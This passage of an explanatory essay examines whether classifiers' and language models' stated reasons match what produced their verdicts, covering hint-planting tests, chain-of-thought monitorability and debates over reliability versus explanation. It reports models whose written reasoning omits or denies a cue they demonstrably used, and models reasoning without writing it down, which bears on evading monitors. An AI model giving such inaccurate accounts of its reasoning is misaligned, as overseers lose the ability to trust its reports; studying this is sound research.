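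Espinosa Zarlenga tested them. On the shortened list of bird concepts, some leaky models hardly improved no matter how many concepts the experimenter corrected. Others improved at least as much as models with little leakage. The leaky models that improved kept the extra information where corrections didn't overwrite it, and their training had included corrected concepts. Adding the special penalty made corrections work in models where they had failed.

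The penalty even worked on an ordinary neural network with no bottleneck. During training, the experimenter set 22 of the network's internal numbers to the correct concept values but never trained it to predict those concepts. Correcting the 22 numbers then improved its labels, which the rest of the network could still influence. A successful correction therefore shows that the label responds properly to a concept a person supplies, but not what produced the score that the person replaced.

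## Reasons that language models state for their verdicts

A language model doesn't need a list of concepts to give reasons. A website can send it a comment with the instruction "Decide whether this breaks the rules, and explain why", and the model will write a verdict and a reason in ordinary sentences. The model generates both as text, and nothing in its design guarantees that the reason matches what produced the verdict.

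### Before the verdict or after it

A language model writes one piece of text at a time. It scores every possible next piece based on all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reason written after the verdict therefore can't have caused it, and the same is true of a category written after "unsafe".

The stated reason can still accurately report what led to the verdict. While writing it, the model has access to the internal numbers it computed when it processed the comment, and these may contain information about what affected the verdict. But the verdict is now part of the text too, so the model could write a reason that usually justifies such a verdict without using those numbers.

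If the reason comes first, the model computes the verdict from the comment and the reason together. Researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought. It may or may not influence the verdict. Suppose the model would give "breaks the rules" a probability of 0.95 before writing anything about the comment to @sam, and 0.97 after writing two sentences about the threat. Those sentences would have had little effect on the verdict. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) cites several studies in which the opening of a chain of thought already indicated the final answer.

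Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often add a check after reaching an answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly with the help of another language model, and found that these checks were largely superficial and rarely led to a real revision. Prompting the models to reflect more deeply fixed 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had failed. Written reflection can therefore change an answer, but a phrase such as "let me check" is weak evidence that it did.

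Current models can also do substantial reasoning without writing it down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved problems with no written working that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that unwritten reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture.

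A moderator needs only seconds to recognize most threats. If the mathematics results carry over to moderation, a current model could recognize them without writing anything first, although this doesn't show that it ignores the reasons it does write.

### Planting a cause

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to add something to the input that changes its verdict, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. Suppose a model labels a comment "allowed", but switches to "threat" when a tester adds the sentence "A senior moderator thinks this is a threat". If the explanation discusses only the comment's menacing tone, it omits something that changed the verdict.

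This inference assumes that the verdict would otherwise have stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. A tester can reduce the problem by making the model always pick the highest-scoring token, or by repeating each run.

Turpin and colleagues used hints like this in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the hint. Other researchers, including a team at Anthropic in 2025, extended the test to reasoning models. In some cases, a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using one.

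Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three fairly small models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The three hints were a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, a line of metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning omitted the hint at least 80 percent of the time, for every combination of model, question set and hint. On larger models, the rate fell as low as 65 percent for one question set.

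These percentages are rough, because another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. It found only 31 percent of the mentions that people found, and only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real. The missed mentions and the false ones nearly cancel in the totals, but the model's judgment of a single case is unreliable.

The test also provides little evidence about how models explain ordinary correct answers. The hint always pointed to an option that the model had not chosen, so when the model had been right, following the hint made it wrong. A model whose explanation omits its reliance on a professor's opinion might still give its real reasons for a correct answer when the question has no hint.

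### Passing by mentioning everything

An older version of the test inserts a single word and checks whether the explanation contains it when the verdict changes. A model can pass by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. Their score is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each inserted word:

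- score = correlation(the explanation contains the word, the word changed the verdict)

Suppose a tester inserts 100 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the verdict.

| Explanations | Contain the word, of 20 that changed the verdict | Contain the word, of 80 that did not | Older test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole comment | 20 | 80 | 100% | None |
| Pick words at random | 15 | 60 | 75% | 0 |
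| Favor words that mattered | 15 | 20 | 75% | 0.42 |

The older test ranks the useless explanation first and can't distinguish the other two.

Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, inserting adjectives and adverbs into short questions about common sense and about whether one sentence follows from another. Within each family, the larger models scored higher. Half of the models were trained to follow instructions. The others only continued text, so they wrote explanations by imitating human examples. Much of the difference between these two groups came from the length of their explanations, not from how well they reported their own reasons. Longer explanations mention more of the inserted words, whether or not those words affected the model's answer.

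Siegel and colleagues conclude from this that if a problem has one natural solution and the model can find it, the model will happen to describe its own reasons even if it has only learned to write what people find convincing. High scores on easy questions may therefore not carry over to cases where people would reject the model's reasons.

The word-insertion test also has narrower faults. Like deletion tests, it can treat a redundant cue, such as a second threat, as irrelevant. The program that looks for the inserted word misses synonyms, and it gives credit even when an explanation says "the word 'angrily' is irrelevant here".

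### Changing the written reasoning

When a model states its reason before its verdict, a tester can alter the reason and let the model finish, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. If the answer stayed the same, they took the reasoning to be post-hoc and saw no strong reason to think it faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that faithfulness by this measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, in the one family of models that Lanham's team tested.

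Siegel and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but with a test that measures something different. A larger model may be able to answer without its written reasoning. It will then fail the alteration test, which measures whether the model needed the text, even if the reasoning is accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava ran two tests of this kind on reasoning that did not mention a hint, and found that the reasoning often affected the answer anyway. In the first test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one setting. In the second, they retrained the model to unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time, then asked for an answer without any written reasoning. For one of the three models, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test, with every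 set of questions and every hint.

They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. The method combines inputs and reasoning from different runs. With invented numbers for the moderation example, it might give:

| Comment | Reasoning | Probability of "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.40 |
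| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.35 |

The direct effect of the hint is 0.40 − 0.10, or 0.30. The indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, is 0.35 − 0.10, or 0.25. In the experiment, the professor's opinion had an indirect effect on all three small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned it. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which reveals the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

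Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. As further evidence, they generated 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. With 16 explanations, the chance for the professor hint was close to 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent for the other two. Generating more explanations made little difference for the other hints.

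This last result is weaker than it sounds, because if each attempt had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would still produce at least one mention about 90 percent of the time. A moderator reads only one explanation, and even with all 16 couldn't tell which to believe.

Calling an explanation incomplete also doesn't excuse every omission. Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that a model behave as people will assume from its explanation helps identify which omissions matter. If a model writes that a comment "threatens to track someone down" and leaves out that the comment also contains an insult, the reader can still predict most of the model's verdicts. If it leaves out that a senior moderator's opinion reversed the verdict, the reader will wrongly expect the same verdict without that opinion.

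*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models disclose the influence of thoughts that researchers insert into their reasoning. One such thought is that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted thoughts affected the models' answers, but the models did not disclose this when asked about those answers. Even when written reasoning causes an answer, the model's later explanation may therefore omit it.

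### Predicting the next verdict

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict its answers to similar questions, without planting cues in the questions. An explanation that reveals how the model decides should help. Suppose a model decides that one patient has heart disease and another does not, and their records differ only in age. A good explanation of the first answer would mention age, and a reader could use it to predict the second.

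Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a record and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another real record that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer on the new record, once with the explanation and once without.
4. The first model answers, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

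- score = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to scores of 0.11 to 0.37. The average score was highest on diabetes records, at 0.43, and lowest on moral dilemmas about traffic accidents, at 0.06. The researchers varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, and reached the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations.

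An explanation could help even if it contained no self-knowledge, by reminding the reader what a sensible model would consider. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
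| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |

A model's own explanations were better than an outsider's in every family, which is good evidence that they contain something an outsider can't supply. But the outsider's explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit. These explanations seem to help prediction mostly because they are sensible accounts of the problem, much as Siegel and colleagues suspected.

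Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 7 percent of cases for the leading models, and up to 15 percent for the smallest, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contradicting an explanation that had looked sound on its own.

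When models predicted people's income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex changed. The researchers think this was because the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, not because they were hiding a bias.

Inconsistent answers account for part of the shortfall, since nobody can fully predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. For Qwen3-32B, the best possible predictor would have scored about 0.78, and the explanations scored 0.36. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 0.91 and 0.35.

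The score is an average, so it can't show that any particular explanation is true. A false explanation that happens to predict well, like Rudin's rule about race, can also score high. The models in this test also had no clear incentive to hide their reasons.

### A correct answer with a false reason

Suppose a model is given a chest X-ray and writes, "There are no lung markings at the edge of the left lung, so this is a collapsed lung." The patient does have a collapsed lung, but it is the one on the right side. A doctor grading the answer would mark the diagnosis correct and the reason wrong.

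That grade doesn't show why the model got the diagnosis right. The model may have detected the missing markings in the correct place but written the wrong side, in which case its reason was sound and its explanation was faulty. It may have detected a chest drain and added a textbook description of a collapsed lung, in which case both were faulty. Or it may have located the missing markings on the wrong side and still reached the right diagnosis, in which case the explanation reports a mistaken reason fairly faithfully.

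Even if a model's stated reason is true of the image, a doctor can't tell from it whether the model used the image. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, models answered many questions about medical images correctly without receiving the images. A model that guesses "collapsed lung" from the wording of the question could also guess the side, and half the time it would be right and the doctor would find nothing to correct.

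If the model wrote its reason first, a tester can learn more by changing the reasoning or the picture:

| Change | If the model still answers "collapsed lung" | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "left" to "right" in the reasoning | The diagnosis did not need the false detail | The false detail affected the diagnosis |
| Replace the reasoning with "Both lungs look normal" | The picture or the question outweighs the written reason | The written reason influences the diagnosis |
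| Keep the reasoning and substitute a healthy X-ray | The text is enough without the evidence | The model relies on the picture too |
| Erase the drain from the X-ray and let the model reason afresh | The drain was not necessary | The drain was a cause that the reason left out |

If the reason came after the diagnosis, the two edits to the text would come too late to affect the diagnosis, so only changes to the picture or the question could show what produced it.

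Even a slip only in the written reason could be serious for a patient, because a doctor who trusted that reason without looking at the X-ray might treat the wrong lung.

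## Arguments that correct answers are enough

A moderator with thousands of flagged comments may never read an explanation, and if the flags are nearly always right, it isn't obvious what the moderator loses by not reading one. Defenders of unexplained classifiers argue that a record of accurate predictions is enough, that people can't give the true reasons for their own decisions either, and that features experts reject can still improve predictions. Some philosophers also defend explanations that are literally false, provided they help people understand the classifier.

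### A good record

The argument from reliability has two premises:

- People have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that is usually right.
- The classifier is usually right.

If both are true, people have good grounds for believing the classifier's labels, even if nobody can see how it works.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) makes this case for computer simulations, which run through too many steps for a person to check. It adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good too. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the argument to medicine. In its example, hospital staff can trust a program's chemotherapy doses because they are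 usually right, even though the staff can't follow the program's calculations.

Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have also harmed patients by trusting a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, quotes the claim that results from rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories behind them.

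Durán and Jongsma also doubt that an explanation would give a doctor better grounds for trust. A heat map comes from another program, which may be as hard to inspect as the classifier, so the doctor would need an explanation of the explanation. This is a fair point, but it applies to reliability too. Durán and Formanek want evidence that a process is reliable and reasons to trust the methods that supplied this evidence, and they admit they can't say where the justification ends. In practice, it ends in tests in both cases. A developer can plant a tag in an X-ray to test a heat map, just as a hospital can test a classifier on patients whose diagnoses it already knows.

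### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence. The examples in the last column apply them to comment moderation.

| Source | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program does the intended calculation and that its results match the world | Comparing its labels with careful human labels on new comments |
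| Robustness analysis | Checking whether differently built models give the same result | Training classifiers of several designs and comparing their flags |
| History of successes and failures | Preferring methods that have worked and avoiding those that have failed | Dropping a design that collapsed on another website |
| Expert knowledge | Drawing on people who know the subject | Having experienced moderators define "threat" and review errors |

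They consider verification and validation strong evidence, and expert knowledge rather weak by itself. Robustness analysis is probably weaker for classifiers than for simulations, because classifiers of different designs can learn the same shortcut from the same training comments.

In his later *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán denies that accuracy alone makes a classifier reliable. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. It had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the original network had not simply memorized the photographs. They also tried to rule out differences in lighting, angle and clothing as explanations for its accuracy. Durán still concludes that nobody has grounds for believing its classifications,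 because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects these to the shape of a face. Besides evidence of technical performance, he therefore asks for evidence that a classifier fits established knowledge and that other researchers have examined it.

Requiring a classifier to fit established knowledge weakens the claim that correct answers are enough, because someone then has to know roughly what the classifier responds to, which is close to asking whether its reasons are good. Durán can reject the face classifier without looking inside it, since no facial feature would be a good reason for the verdict. An X-ray classifier is harder to judge, because an X-ray can contain both signs of disease and a hospital tag, and the classifier could be responding to either.

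Durán and Jongsma seem unsure how much transparency is needed. They present reliability as an alternative to transparency, but also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out this conflict in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021). Durán and Jongsma repeat in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that their approach doesn't require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings.

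Another limit on the argument is that good grounds for believing a result aren't enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a program reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### Reliable on which cases

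The main objection is that developers measure reliability on one set of cases and people use the classifier on another. Even within one set, reliability depends on which cases are counted. In the invented test of 100 comments, the classifier was right 91 percent of the time, but only 12 of the 18 comments it labeled "insult" were insults. A moderator who sees that label should therefore expect it to be right about 67 percent of the time.

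The problem grows when a classifier is used somewhere new. Durán concedes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its results came close to the local doctors' best judgment. Its American record gave those hospitals little reason to prefer its advice, though the disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong. The 2025 review quotes a warning that a model's trial results may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city.

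Time can have the same effect. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that diagnoses the severity of cancer. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so when a scan is unclear, the program rightly uses their zip code as evidence of a serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep sending patients from that area for surgery they don't need. Ordinary checks could easily miss the mistake, because once a surgeon has removed a tumor, nobody can observe whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomized trials would reveal it.

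Durán and Jongsma reply that their list of evidence is open-ended and could include estimates of the program's uncertainty. These estimates help when a patient looks different from those in the training data, but a patient from the old factory district would not. Only the link between the zip code and the disease has changed. A doctor who knew that the program used zip codes could have asked for a new test of the program when the factory closed.

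Much depends on what "reliable" means. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes Durán's approach as frequentist, meaning that it is based on how often a process has been right. Durán prefers to call a process reliable if it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. This is a better standard for someone who has to use the classifier next year, but a test score alone can't show that the classifier meets it. Knowing what the classifier responds to helps people judge which new cases resemble the test cases.

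In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) object to treating tests and explanations as alternatives. They argue that hospitals should test a model thoroughly whether or not it comes with explanations. But trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients a doctor sees, so an explanation that exposes an implausible model before the trial could save a lot of trouble. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs, because they think a complex classifier is more like an X-ray machine. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to know something about how the machine can fail. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

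These replies do not answer a sizable part of the argument. When a task is narrow, its inputs are stable, and the classifier is regularly tested against fresh labels, a good record can be enough reason to believe a prediction. Cinà and colleagues themselves say a tool that speeds up the reconstruction of medical images might not need to be explainable.

### The same standard for people

Few people can say how they recognize a handwritten 2, and human experts often can't report the true reasons for their judgments either. Other people still accept those judgments if the experts have a good record. According to the argument from parity, a classifier with an equally good record deserves the same treatment, so insisting on its true reasons is a double standard.

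In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence for the premise about people. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and when the experimenters suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it. Researchers who plant hints in questions for language models use much the same design and find similar omissions.

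*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) notes that doctors decide whom to admit to intensive care partly by intuition or implicit bias, and that hospitals often don't hold them to the standard of explanation that people expect of AI. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues reject two assumptions behind that higher standard: that medical AI should be more transparent than human decision-makers, and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions.

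Jessica Hullman, in *Not being able to say why you see a 2...* (2021), discusses a reply by her co-blogger Keith, who argues that failing to understand people is no reason to give up on understanding models, because the two are different kinds of thing. A person is part of a reality that may always be too complex to understand, but a model is an abstraction that somebody built, and people can understand it completely if it is simple enough.

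Hullman isn't sure the distinction works for large neural networks, and that doubt seems right. Each unit in a network does a simple calculation, but understanding one unit explains little about what millions of them do together, so a network can be an abstraction and still be unreadable. Hullman instead suggests a partial answer to the original puzzle. Someone who can't describe the lines and curves that make a 2 might still say they probably recognized it from visual memory for written symbols. That answer gives a person who wants to fix a mistake a place to start looking.

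Keith's better argument, in the same post, is that developers can often choose a different model. A developer can sometimes replace a classifier with a simpler one that works equally well, which nobody can do with a radiologist's brain. One reader of the post, who was predicting which electric poles might start fires, reported that a simple logistic regression did as well as the more complex models the team preferred. When a readable model performs equally well, the comparison with people gives no reason to use an unreadable one.

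The evidence about people also covers fewer cases than the argument needs. A comment on the post quotes a 1980 paper by K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who attributed inaccurate reports to questions about information that people had never consciously attended to. People asked such questions have to infer their reasons because they can't remember them. That is true of the stocking shoppers and anyone recognizing a 2, but much less true of a moderator who looked up the rule on threats and compared it with the comment. Some human reports therefore deserve more trust than others, and a fair standard for machines would include the same distinction.

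Even if the premise about people were entirely true, equal treatment would still place some requirements on classifiers, because some human decision-makers have a legal duty to give reasons and others work under supervision or face appeals. A single classifier can also repeat one mistake across a whole country, and Cinà and colleagues cite the speed at which AI spreads as a reason for closer human oversight. Classifiers are also much easier to investigate than people. A tester can give a classifier the same comment a thousand times, changing one word each time, whereas a moderator would remember the comment, which could affect later judgments. If finding the real reasons takes less effort for machines, a higher standard for them needn't be unfair.

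Explanations can make people worse at supervising a classifier, which gives the parity argument some practical support. Véliz and colleagues worry that people trust algorithms too readily, and wonder whether transparency would prevent this. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that healthcare workers seemed less able to find and correct major errors when they used models that emphasized explainability. This is a good reason not to show every user an explanation, but developers and auditors could still look for the true reasons.

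### Shortcuts that improve predictions

A feature that experts reject can still carry information, so a classifier forced to ignore it may give fewer correct answers. If correct answers are the aim, the classifier should use every feature that helps.

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, worked out how much a shortcut can add. They call a feature stable if its relationship to the label is the same in every setting, and unstable if the relationship changes. Suppose threatening phrases are a stable sign of rule-breaking and "@" names are an unstable one. If p is a probability, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the best way to combine the two signs is:

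- combined odds = odds from the stable feature × odds from the unstable feature ÷ prior odds

The prior odds are the odds for a comment about which nothing else is known. The researchers write the rule with logarithms of the odds, so the multiplication becomes addition. The rule holds if the two features are independent given the label. This means that among rule-breaking comments, those with a threatening phrase are just as likely to contain an "@" as those without one, and the same is true among allowed comments.

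Suppose half of all comments break the rules, so the prior odds are 1. A threatening phrase alone gives a 0.7 probability that a comment breaks the rules, or odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. An "@" alone gives a probability of 0.8, or odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the odds gives 9.33, or a probability of 0.90. If the classifier ignored the "@", the probability would be 0.70.

Suppose the website then starts adding "@" names to friendly automatic replies, so only 20 percent of comments with an "@" break the rules. The odds from the "@" fall to 0.25 and the product is 0.58. The true probability for a comment with both features is now 0.37, but an unadjusted classifier still gives 0.90.

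| What the classifier does with the "@" | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it as it did in training | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ignores it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Uses it correctly for the current site | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Ignoring the shortcut reduces the error after the change but doesn't give the right answer. A probability of 0.70 is correct on average for comments with a threatening phrase, but too high for those that also contain an "@". With a cut-off of 0.5, both the unadjusted classifier and the cautious one would flag comments with both features, although most are now allowed.

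Independence matters because the rule otherwise counts the same evidence twice. If "find where you live" and "where you live" each give a probability of 0.7, the rule would combine them into 0.84, although the second phrase adds no evidence to the first.

### Relearning a shortcut without new labels

A developer could correct the classifier by labeling new comments, but Eastwood and colleagues show how to do it without them. In a simplified version, the developer provisionally marks every new comment with a threatening phrase as rule-breaking and every other comment as allowed. Some marks will be wrong, but the developer can estimate how often from the stable feature's known reliability. The corrected probability for comments with an "@" is then:

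- (share of them marked as rule-breaking + a − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of allowed comments that are marked correctly, and b is the same share for rule-breaking comments. If both are 0.7 and 38 percent of comments with an "@" are marked as rule-breaking, the result is 0.08 / 0.4, or 0.2. Putting this into the combining rule gives the correct 0.37. The stable feature can be quite weak as long as it does better than chance, though a weak one requires more comments.

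The researchers tested the full method on artificial data in which the stable feature matched the label 75 percent of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95 percent of the time in one training set and 70 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test set. Ordinary training reached 9.9 percent accuracy on the test set, and a method that kept only stable features reached 74.9 percent. The full method, which relearns the shortcut, reached 89.2 percent, close to the best possible 90 percent. It also reached 88.6 percent on artificial data that violated the independence condition, and the researchers don't fully know why.

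The gains were smaller on real pictures. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, relearning beat ordinary training by 1 to 6 percentage points. On medical tissue images, all the methods did about equally well once the researchers tuned them properly. The large gains therefore came from data that the experimenters designed to contain a strong shortcut that reverses.

The method poses a problem for the view that correct answers are enough, because it must separate stable features from unstable ones before it can use the unstable ones safely. It separates them by comparing several training sets, so nobody has to read an explanation, but the separation is still knowledge about the classifier's reasons. In Marks's problem, the shortcut never varies, so the method would have nothing to compare. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) warns that harmful shortcuts can easily go unnoticed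 until a classifier behaves unexpectedly in use. The researchers looked for them by finding real photographs that contained a suspected shortcut without the object that usually accompanies it.

### Patterns that people can't see

A 2019 experiment extends the case for shortcuts to features that people can't see. Small, invisible changes to a photograph can make a network classify a dog as a cat. A team at MIT led by Andrew Ilyas argued that the changes add real patterns that predict the label "cat" in ordinary photographs, whereas many researchers had treated such errors as glitches.

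To test this, the team altered photographs in this way and labeled each one with the wrong class that the alteration was meant to produce. A person would have seen dogs labeled as cats in the resulting training set. A new network trained on it nevertheless classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It could only have learned to do so from the invisible patterns, so they must carry information about the real classes.

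The result makes it harder to dismiss a feature just because it looks like noise, and it fits the finding by Carter and colleagues that networks can classify pictures from a few scattered pixels. But the experiment also depends on the pattern being easy to add to a picture of anything. A pattern that predicts "cat" in ordinary users' photographs is poor evidence in a photograph from someone who wants to fool the classifier. Comment moderation always has such people, since users who learn what triggers a flag will try to avoid it.

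### Explanations that are false but useful

The last argument is that an explanation of a classifier could be literally false and still help people understand the classifier. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false, such as models of gases whose molecules take up no space. An explanation of a classifier is also a simplified model of something complicated.

The philosopher Will Fleisher uses this comparison to defend post-hoc explanations against Rudin's charge that they "must be wrong". A scientific model can be wrong in some respect and still give real understanding. Emily Sullivan, also a philosopher, agrees that falsehood by itself isn't the problem. But scientists have to show that a distortion is harmless for their purpose, and Sullivan finds that leading feature attribution methods often fail this test.

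Keith's blog post has a good example of a falsehood with known limits. Navigators can use flat triangles for short distances but need triangles on a sphere for long ones. The angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. On the Earth's surface, a triangle with sides of 10 kilometers exceeds this by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, which is too little to notice at sea. A triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way around the world apart, has three right angles, or 270 degrees. Navigators can use geometry to calculate the error, so they know when assuming a flat surface is harmless and when it would be disastrous.

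Attributions rarely come with such limits. Consider again the classifier that gives a comment 0.6 if it contains either or both of two threats, plus 0.4 if it contains "damn". For a comment with all three phrases, the Shapley attributions are 0.3 for each threat and 0.4 for "damn". It is false that each threat adds 0.3, because the second threat adds nothing once the first is there. Suppose the website removes comments that score above 0.5, and a user relies on the attributions to decide what to delete:

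| Deleted from the comment | Score the user expects | Actual score | Does the user expect the right verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "damn" | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes, removed |
| One threat | 0.7 | 1.0 | Yes, removed |
| Both threats | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes, allowed |
| One threat and "damn" | 0.3 | 0.6 | No, the website removes it again |

The falsehood does no harm in the first three cases, even though one of the expected scores is far from correct. It misleads the user in the fourth, and the user can't tell this from the three attributions. A falsehood is harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the answer to the user's question, so the same attributions can be good enough for one user and not for another. Rudin's example about race is worse, because a judge would want to know whether the model used race, and the explanation gets that wrong.

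One remedy is to add numbers for combinations of features. This classifier needs only one such number. Each threat adds 0.6, "damn" adds 0.4, and the presence of both threats subtracts 0.6. In a later post, Hullman describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg about a general version of this remedy. The expanded attributions describe a model exactly if they cover combinations up to the size of the largest one that affects its output. But a comment of 20 words contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a neural network may respond to much larger groups. Researchers can therefore guarantee an accurate simplification for simple models, which people could understand anyway, but the guarantee is of little use for the models that most need explaining.

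Von Luxburg also distinguished cases in which both sides want an accurate explanation from cases in which the side giving it does not. Different attribution methods can produce very different results for the same prediction, so a company that would rather not reveal why it refused a loan could choose the method whose simplifications suit it. Scientists also choose their simplifications, but other scientists can usually check the result against the thing it describes. An applicant without access to the model can't check the company's explanation in this way.

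Hullman mentions a still weaker defense, that even a meaningless explanation has some value if it leads people to better decisions, but calls this a shaky basis for a research program. Like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, such explanations would help only by signaling when the classifier is wrong. That signal could fail when the classifier is used at another hospital or on another website, so someone would have to test it again in each new place.

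## Uses of a classifier that depend on its reasons

A classifier's record of accurate predictions is often enough for someone who only wants a forecast. It may not be enough for a doctor who changes a patient's treatment because of the forecast, an applicant who wants to challenge it, a student who hopes to learn from it, or a developer who wants to use the classifier in a new setting. Some of these people need the classifier to have good reasons, and others need a faithful explanation of whatever reasons it has.

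### Deciding which patients go home

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

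Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, says their risk is lower "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

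The model estimated how many asthma patients die under the usual care, but the doctors needed to know how many would die if sent home. More tests on past patients could not have exposed the difference between these death rates, because those patients had also received intensive care. Correcting the rule would probably have made the model look slightly worse on such tests. Sending some asthma patients home to measure their death rate would have been unethical.

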